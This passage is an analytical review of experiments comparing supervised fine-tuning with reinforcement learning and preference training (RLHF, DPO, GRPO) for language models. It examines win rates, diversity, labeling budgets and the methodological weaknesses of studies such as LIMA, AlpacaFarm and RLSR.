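The best-known challenge to RLHF from another developer is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, using the ordinary SFT loss and no reward model. Most of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. People compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models.

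| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The LIMA paper emphasizes that LIMA's answers were as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Those figures count every tie in LIMA's favor. Counting ties the other way, text-davinci-003 was at least as good as LIMA 56% of the time, and GPT-4 82% of the time. LIMA's nine-point lead over text-davinci-003 has a standard error of about five points if each prompt was judged once, so the two may have been equally good.

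Even a tie is impressive for a model with 1,000 examples and no RLHF, but it doesn't measure what RLHF is worth. LIMA and 003 also differ in their pretrained models and their example answers. If $b$ is the advantage of LIMA's pretrained model, $d$ the advantage of its examples and $\rho$ what RLHF added to 003, all in units of reward, the gap between the two models is roughly

$$\Delta = b + d - \rho$$

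Ignoring ties, LIMA beat 003 56% of the time, so $\Delta$ is about 0.2. If RLHF added 1.0 to 003, as InstructGPT's full RLHF stage seems to have done over its SFT baseline, then LIMA's other advantages added about 1.2. If RLHF added only 0.2, they added 0.4. The win rates fit either case, and OpenAI has published too little about 003's pretraining and data for outsiders to tell which is right. The GPT-4 result has the same problem in reverse, because GPT-4 was already a much stronger model before fine-tuning.

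The result shows that a model can reach 003's level on prompts like these without RLHF. It leaves open how much RLHF would have improved LIMA. The choice of prompts also matters, because the researchers wrote most of the test set and part of the training set, and 003's customers may have wanted other things.

The comparison with Alpaca is better controlled. Alpaca 65B started from the same pretrained model as LIMA and also had only supervised training, but it learned from 52 times as many examples, which 003 had generated. LIMA's lead over Alpaca corresponds to a reward gap of 0.7, about three times its lead over 003. Changing the supervised examples therefore changed the result by more than the gap between LIMA and an RLHF model, as the FLAN and T0 results in the InstructGPT paper would suggest.

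LIMA did less well on safety. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. Christiano's critics expected this kind of failure from supervised training, but ten prompts are too few to show much, and LIMA's training set had very few examples of refusing a harmful request.

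## Experiments that fix the data or the budget

Since 2023, researchers have run several of the control experiments missing from the early assistant papers. They start from one pretrained model, give each method the same data or the same annotation budget, and keep as much else fixed as they can. Most of these experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only one of the main studies had people judge the finished models. The experiments are better controlled than OpenAI's or Meta's, but their models are less like the products that made RLHF famous.

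### AlpacaFarm: PPO against best-of-n and more demonstrations

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, rebuilt the InstructGPT recipe on Meta's LLaMA 7B. They started from Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers by text-davinci-003, and set aside 10,000 examples for SFT, 10,000 instructions for comparisons and 20,000 for PPO. Crowdworkers compared pairs of the SFT model's answers to the comparison instructions for $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison.

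Crowdworkers also compared each finished model with text-davinci-003 on 805 new instructions. The right-hand column shows an estimate, based on those win rates, of how each model would do against the SFT model.

| Model | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) | Implied win rate against SFT on 10,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1 | 61 |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7 | 56 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 45.7 | 51 |
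| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3 | 50 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7 | 46 |
| SFT, then fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9 | 43 |
| Pretrained LLaMA 7B | 6.5 | 8 |

PPO beat its SFT starting point by almost 11 points, more than four standard errors, so adding RLHF clearly helped. But most of the gain in reward came from SFT, which raised it by 2.4 over the pretrained model. PPO added another 0.4.

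The model trained on 52,000 examples is close to a control that InstructGPT lacked, because it learned text-davinci-003's answers to all the instructions used in the comparisons and PPO. A wider range of prompts therefore can't explain PPO's lead. Human judges saw no improvement from five times as many demonstrations, but a substantial one from 10,000 comparisons.

In *AlpacaFarm*, text-davinci-003 wrote the demonstrations and was also the opponent, so a model that imitated it perfectly would win only half the time. Training on human comparisons doesn't have this limit. Demonstrations from a better writer might have raised the SFT models' scores, but the paper didn't test this.

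The study also tried two ways of fine-tuning on selected answers, either of which might have replaced PPO in InstructGPT. Fine-tuning on the answer that crowdworkers preferred in each pair made the model worse, if anything. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which drew many new answers and kept those the reward model scored highest, gained 1.4 points, well within the noise. These results count against the idea that fine-tuning on preferred answers would have matched InstructGPT, although OpenAI's preferred answers were the best of four to nine rather than the best of two. Dubois and colleagues also drew the pairs at temperature 1.0 but tested most models at 0.7, and the better of two more random answers may be no better than a typical answer at the lower setting.

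Best-of-n did better than any of the models fine-tuned on selected answers. The paper reports its win rate as 50.7% for $n = 1024$ in one place and 51% for $n = 16$ in another, so either 64 times as many samples did not raise the win rate or one of the values of $n$ is mislabeled.

Length is again a serious rival explanation. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16's averaged 570, and PPO's averaged 637. (The paper prints "637 tokens" for PPO, but that must be an error because the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens.) If, as assumed earlier, judges choose an equally good answer 60% of the time when it is twice as long, PPO's extra length alone would give it a win rate of about 62% against the SFT model, close to the implied rate of 61%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers. They also blame length for the crowdworkers'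 strange ranking of the 7B PPO model above ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

The quality of the comparisons mattered as much as the algorithm. The researchers trained one PPO model on preferences from 13 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Human judges gave that model a 43% win rate, no better than SFT. PPO trained on the unflipped choices of a single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and PPO trained on human choices reached 55%. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time before the flipping. Afterwards they would have agreed about

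$$0.75 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 = 57.5\%$$

of the time, which leaves a reward model little to learn from 10,000 pairs.

### Unfamiliar requests and less varied answers

An average win rate on one test set can hide how well a model handles requests unlike its training data and how varied its answers are. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured both for SFT, best-of-16 and PPO models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. For summarization they trained LLaMA 7B on the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. For general instructions they used the models from *AlpacaFarm*. GPT-4 judged each model's answer against a reference answer.

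On Reddit posts, best-of-16 did best, then PPO, then SFT. All three did worse by similar amounts on news articles, which none of the models had trained on, and the order stayed the same. The reward model was only slightly less accurate on news (71.6%, down from 75.8%), so best-of-16's drop came mostly from the SFT model it sampled from.

On general instructions, PPO performed best, followed by best-of-16. The performance of all three methods dropped by about the same amount on the standard *AlpacaFarm* test. On a harder test, whose requests each contained several steps that built on one another, PPO's performance dropped much less than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be why RLHF models seem so much better in everyday use, where people make requests unlike those in the training data.

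The paper's measure of generalization is the drop in win rate, in percentage points, from familiar to unfamiliar inputs, but equal drops in points can mean different drops in reward. A model that falls from 50% to 40% loses 0.41 units of reward, while one that falls from 30% to 20% loses 0.54. SFT may therefore have lost slightly more reward where the drops looked equal. In direct comparisons, PPO and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 points against SFT in the move to the standard test. The paper's best evidence that RLHF helps with unfamiliar requests comes from the more demanding test, but this is a single test set, and its judge may favor longer answers, which the PPO model tends to write.

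Reinforcement learning also had a cost. To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. One of their three measures turns every summary into a vector that represents its meaning and averages how far apart the summaries of one post are:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \overline{\cos}_i\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of posts and $\overline{\cos}_i$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of summaries of post $i$. A score near 0 means the model gives almost the same summary every time. PPO's summaries of the same post varied far less than SFT's by this measure and by a count of distinct word sequences. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no difference.

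PPO's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than SFT's, while best-of-16's were at least as varied as SFT's on the same two measures. So the loss of variety seems to come from reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. Janus had withdrawn a similar claim about text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without PPO. Kirk and colleagues believe theirs is the first rigorous demonstration of the effect across different inputs.

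Raising the KL penalty, which should keep the PPO model closer to the more varied SFT model, lowered both the quality and the variety of the PPO model's outputs. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety on general instructions, though their measures are suited to short texts.

A team that wants many varied story drafts, or varied test prompts to attack another model with, may do better with the SFT model. Best-of-n also needs variety, because it gains nothing from near-identical candidates. This may be part of the reason best-of-n added so little on top of PPO in WebGPT.

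### One budget split between demonstrations and comparisons

*AlpacaFarm* gave the second stage extra human labels. *Balancing the Budget*, a Georgia Tech study, instead fixed the total number of training examples, so each added comparison replaced a demonstration. For totals from 100 to 20,000, it used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples as demonstrations and the rest as preference pairs for DPO after the SFT stage. The study covered summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school math in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

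With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the models improved as the share of preference data rose, as long as some demonstrations remained. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples of which a quarter were demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 of which three quarters were. Replacing DPO with a related method, KTO, gave the same pattern.

Without any SFT demonstrations, DPO barely improved the smaller models on any task, and even the 8B model improved only modestly in math. The pretrained model often answered a math problem with a single word or phrase, and preference training alone didn't teach it to work through the steps in the required format. The DPO loss measures each answer against the starting model's probabilities, so it is hard to reach a style that the starting model almost never uses. Spending even a tenth of the budget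 on demonstrations fixed the format and raised scores on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, by 15 to 20%.

Early teams had settled on a similar split without running this experiment. Demonstrations were 28% of the labeled prompts in InstructGPT and about 22% of the demonstrations and comparisons collected for WebGPT. However, each InstructGPT ranking took more work than a single comparison.

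These results count a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, which is rarely true. If they cost $c_S$ and $c_P$, a budget $B$ buys any mix of $n_S$ demonstrations and $n_P$ comparisons with

$$c_S\, n_S + c_P\, n_P = B$$

Suppose a demonstration costs $1 and a comparison 67 cents. Then $10,000 buys either 10,000 demonstrations or about 3,300 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, and the results above clearly favor the mixture. If a comparison costs $5 instead, a mixture in the same ratio contains only about 625 demonstrations and 1,900 comparisons. The researchers recomputed their curves with demonstrations costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as comparisons. Demonstrations alone were better only for small budgets or when a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

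Nobody seems to have firm prices for human labels. *Balancing the Budget* uses prices from earlier work, 50 cents to $1 for a demonstration and 67 cents for a comparison, and concludes that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. But those prices give a ratio of 0.75 to 1.5. WebGPT's labeling times give a ratio of 1.5. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), another fixed-budget study, puts a human comparison at about $1.30, while crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* cost 30 cents.

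Banerjee and colleagues mainly compared human with model-written preference data, so they didn't test demonstrations against comparisons. But they trained the SFT stage on the preferred answer from each pair, so they used each label they bought twice. A team can do this whenever the preferred answers are good enough to imitate. Buying up to $1,000 of one human dataset, or 769 comparisons, hardly improved their models' helpfulness, which fits the finding that preference data helps only above about 1,000 examples.

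The Georgia Tech results may not apply to InstructGPT, because the two projects used different kinds of preference data. The Georgia Tech researchers took their preference pairs from existing public or synthetic datasets and trained with DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Each pair contains a complete good answer, much as a demonstration does, plus a bad one for contrast. OpenAI's labelers mostly ranked answers written by OpenAI's own models, and such answers are less likely to teach a model something it couldn't already write. The Georgia Tech researchers also used LoRA throughout, never trained a separate reward model, and relied on GPT-4o to judge summaries and helpfulness. On math, the task with the clearest right answers, even the best split improved only modestly on demonstrations alone.

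### When the teacher is as strong as the critic

A second training stage can look valuable because the first one used poor demonstrations. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI feedback, where a strong language model replaces the human labelers. Popular open recipes used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, which writes the demonstrations, and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic, which compares answers.

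The researchers used the same prompts for every method, taken from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For the two-stage method, they ran SFT on 10% of the prompts and DPO on the critic's choices for the other 90%. For the supervised method, the teacher answered all the prompts. They applied both methods to several kinds of pretrained model and measured win rates against text-davinci-003.

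After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, training on feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points over SFT alone. SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback stage, matched or beat this two-stage training in every case. Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-4's answers brought very little further gain. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

GPT-4 served as both critic and final judge, which favored the two-stage method. That makes the method's failure to win more convincing than it would be with independent judges. But GPT-4 may also give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitated it.

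Part of the explanation is that when GPT-4 compares two weak answers, it can only identify the better one, whereas an answer it writes itself gives the model in training a strong example to learn from.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback, with good reason. Having GPT-4 write an answer costs less than having it compare two, because a comparison means reading a longer input, but people often find comparing easier than writing. The student models were also far weaker than GPT-4, so imitation could improve them a lot. A strong model that learns from paid labelers may already write about as well as they do, as Meta found with Llama 2's supervised answers, in which case more human demonstrations can't help much.

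Still, the lesson about weak demonstrations applies to people too. InstructGPT's labelers wrote short demonstrations but could recognize a better answer when a model produced one. To that extent, their comparisons compensated for demonstrations that they could have written more carefully, at least for simple requests.

### A reward made from demonstrations

None of the experiments so far isolates reinforcement learning, because the second stage always brings new judgments with it. The researchers behind *RLSR*, at the company Inflection AI, removed this difference by building the reward from the SFT data itself. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each earns a reward equal to the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the dataset's own answer:

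$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the answer in the dataset, and $E$ is a separate model that turns a text into a vector (the embedding) representing its meaning. An answer that makes the same points in different words scores well, whereas the SFT loss would penalize it token by token. This meets one of Stiennon and colleagues' complaints about imitation, that it treats a harmless synonym like an invented fact. The opposite error seems likely, though. Two answers that differ only in one wrong number will often have nearly the same embedding.

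The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simpler relative of PPO that scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. With Qwen2.5 7B and Infinity, a dataset of 100,000 examples, SFT reached a win rate of 21.0% on AlpacaEval, a test judged by a model. Reinforcement learning from the same examples reached 26.3%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 30.7%. Converting these win rates to reward gaps implies that the two-stage model would beat the SFT model about 62% of the time, close to PPO's implied result in *AlpacaFarm* but without any human comparisons.

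The standard benchmark scores in the table suggest what changed. They are for the same 7B model after training on another dataset, Tulu, with the larger of the paper's two embedding models.

| Benchmark (%) | Pretrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning only | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 41.6 |
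| Hendrycks MATH | 25.0 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 64.6 |

SFT lowered three of the four scores, while reinforcement learning from the same data left them almost unchanged. A method that changed the model less would produce this result. For Qwen, the learning rate was ten times lower in reinforcement learning than in SFT, and a small KL penalty also limited how much the model changed. The benchmark differences may therefore depend more on how far each run moved the model than on whether it trained by imitation or by reward.

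The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers tuned the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs for stability but used a single rate for every SFT run. WebGPT's researchers had found that careful tuning of the SFT baseline closed much of the gap to PPO, and *RLSR* has no such tuning. The SFT runs also used different training software, because the SFT module of the main software was unstable, and the reinforcement learning runs used more computation. The embedding model carries knowledge from its own training, so the two methods didn't learn from quite the same information, though even an embedding model with 33 million parameters was enough to produce the 26.3%.

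### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning on correct answers

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran a more careful comparison on tasks with exact answers. In each task, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in a few steps, then give a count, sum or median. A program checks the answer, so the experiment involves no human preferences or learned reward model. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways with the same prompts and checker, using three random seeds per setting.

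Rejection sampling fine-tuning drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model, kept every correct one and fine-tuned the model on those. (Meta's version for Llama 2 kept the answer that a reward model scored highest.) GRPO drew eight answers at a time from the model being trained and updated it after each batch. Each method drew 19,200 answers in total when it used all 100 prompts.

GRPO turns the checker's marks into a weight for each answer:

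$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation over the eight answers. If two of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model learns to write more like the first and less like the second. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is 0 and the prompt teaches nothing. Rejection sampling fine-tuning gives every correct answer the same weight and throws the wrong ones away. Easy prompts therefore dominate what it learns from. On a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept.

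The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, on which the base model scored 67.3%. The selected prompts are the 73 that the base model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling fine-tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 selected | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

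GRPO did better every time, although Chaudhry had searched 27 settings for rejection sampling fine-tuning and none for GRPO. GRPO would still be ahead if every answer that the supervised model didn't finish within the length limit counted as right and every one that GRPO's model didn't finish counted as wrong. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. It made the model succeed on the first try far more often, but did not make it able to solve new problems, since the base model already solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts.

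Chaudhry registered the comparison on the selected prompts before any training run, and added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results. In the registration, Chaudhry had predicted that choosing informative prompts would let rejection sampling fine-tuning recover most of GRPO's lead, but it recovered none of it. Sampling fresh answers helped a little. Three rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning, each drawing answers from the latest version of the model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

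The two methods still differed in more than their loss. GRPO learned from wrong answers and resampled 300 times, which Chaudhry treats as part of the method. On longer and harder problems, the GRPO model exceeded the length limit so often that Chaudhry draws no conclusion about them. An exact checker also makes reinforcement learning safer than in RLHF, because the model can't find a wrong answer that scores well. With a learned reward model, the same resampling could produce the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

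### What reinforcement learning adds after strong demonstrations

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, started with 1,200 perfect demonstrations for training, which they had because the program that generates their tasks also supplies the right answers. Each of the 1,877 synthetic tasks describes a faulty training job for a language model, and the model being trained has to name the fault and supply corrected settings. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit. Again, the experiment used no human preferences.

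The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT, with GRPO, and with SFT followed by GRPO. Scores are averages out of 1. The held-out set contains task variants they did not use in any training or tuning.

| Test set | Untrained | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Held-out variants | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

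On the task types Sagtani and Garg had chosen in advance for the main test, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100 to SFT on the hard set and 0.33 points on the held-out set. The first confidence interval includes zero, and the second barely excludes it. Before the full run, they had written that they would call a gain of this size "modest but measurable". They had also amended their original plan, which was to compare SFT with GRPO from scratch. In a pilot, SFT nearly solved the tasks while GRPO learned nothing, so they changed the question and recorded the change before going on.

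GRPO may have added little because the model's remaining errors after SFT were mostly the same on each attempt. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model didn't solve perfectly, three separate attempts earned identical scores. When all the answers in a group have the same score, GRPO gives each of them a weight of 0. Sagtani and Garg present this explanation as a hypothesis, and they expect GRPO to help more where a model is right on some attempts and wrong on others, as Chaudhry's base model was.

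The study also used little reinforcement learning, with 60 steps at a learning rate of one millionth and one random seed, while Chaudhry ran 300 steps at a rate fifty times higher. GRPO from the untrained model gained only 1.6 points on the hard tasks, which suggests that these settings were too weak to teach the model much even when it had a lot left to learn. The study is good evidence that perfect demonstrations can be extremely efficient, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning has little to add after them.

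### Where the results agree and clash

In the studies that had useful demonstrations, SFT produced most of the improvement over the pretrained model, but its returns then fell quickly. *AlpacaFarm* found no gain from increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000. Sharma and colleagues also saw performance flatten as they added SFT prompts, but a stronger teacher raised it again. *Balancing the Budget* found that, beyond about 1,000 examples, adding a comparison usually helped more than adding a demonstration.

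Results differ on whether a second stage helps after good SFT. It helped in *AlpacaFarm* and in Kirk and colleagues' tests, but hardly at all in those of Sharma and colleagues or Sagtani and Garg. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) ran over 300 experiments on several model families and also found cases in which SFT beat preference training. One difference between the two groups is whether the feedback contained information that the demonstrations lacked. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* had preferences that text-davinci-003's answers didn't fully satisfy. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, or when the demonstrations were perfect answers, the feedback could add little. *RLSR* doesn't fit this account, because its reward came from the demonstrations themselves and still produced a sizeable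 gain. Either a poorly tuned SFT baseline or a real weakness in token-by-token imitation could explain that gain.

Starting reinforcement learning or preference training directly from a pretrained model also gave mixed results. It failed on math in *Balancing the Budget*, where the base model often didn't attempt the steps, but it worked in *RLSR* and for Chaudhry. Chaudhry's base model already got 42.5% of its sampled answers right, so training had many correct answers to reinforce.

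Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on selected answers in both studies that compared them, *AlpacaFarm* and Chaudhry's. Chaudhry cites other work in which supervised training on filtered answers from the current model came close to GRPO, so how often a team samples new answers from the model may matter a great deal. The evidence on PPO and best-of-n is more mixed, with PPO doing better on general instructions and best-of-n doing better on summaries and in WebGPT.

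The choice of judge could explain some of these conflicting results. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulated judges preferred the one trained on 52,000. People rated PPO about four points above best-of-1024, but the simulated judges put them less than two points apart, which is within the noise. The other studies that measured preferences for whole answers used language models as judges, and several of their rankings depend on differences of that size.
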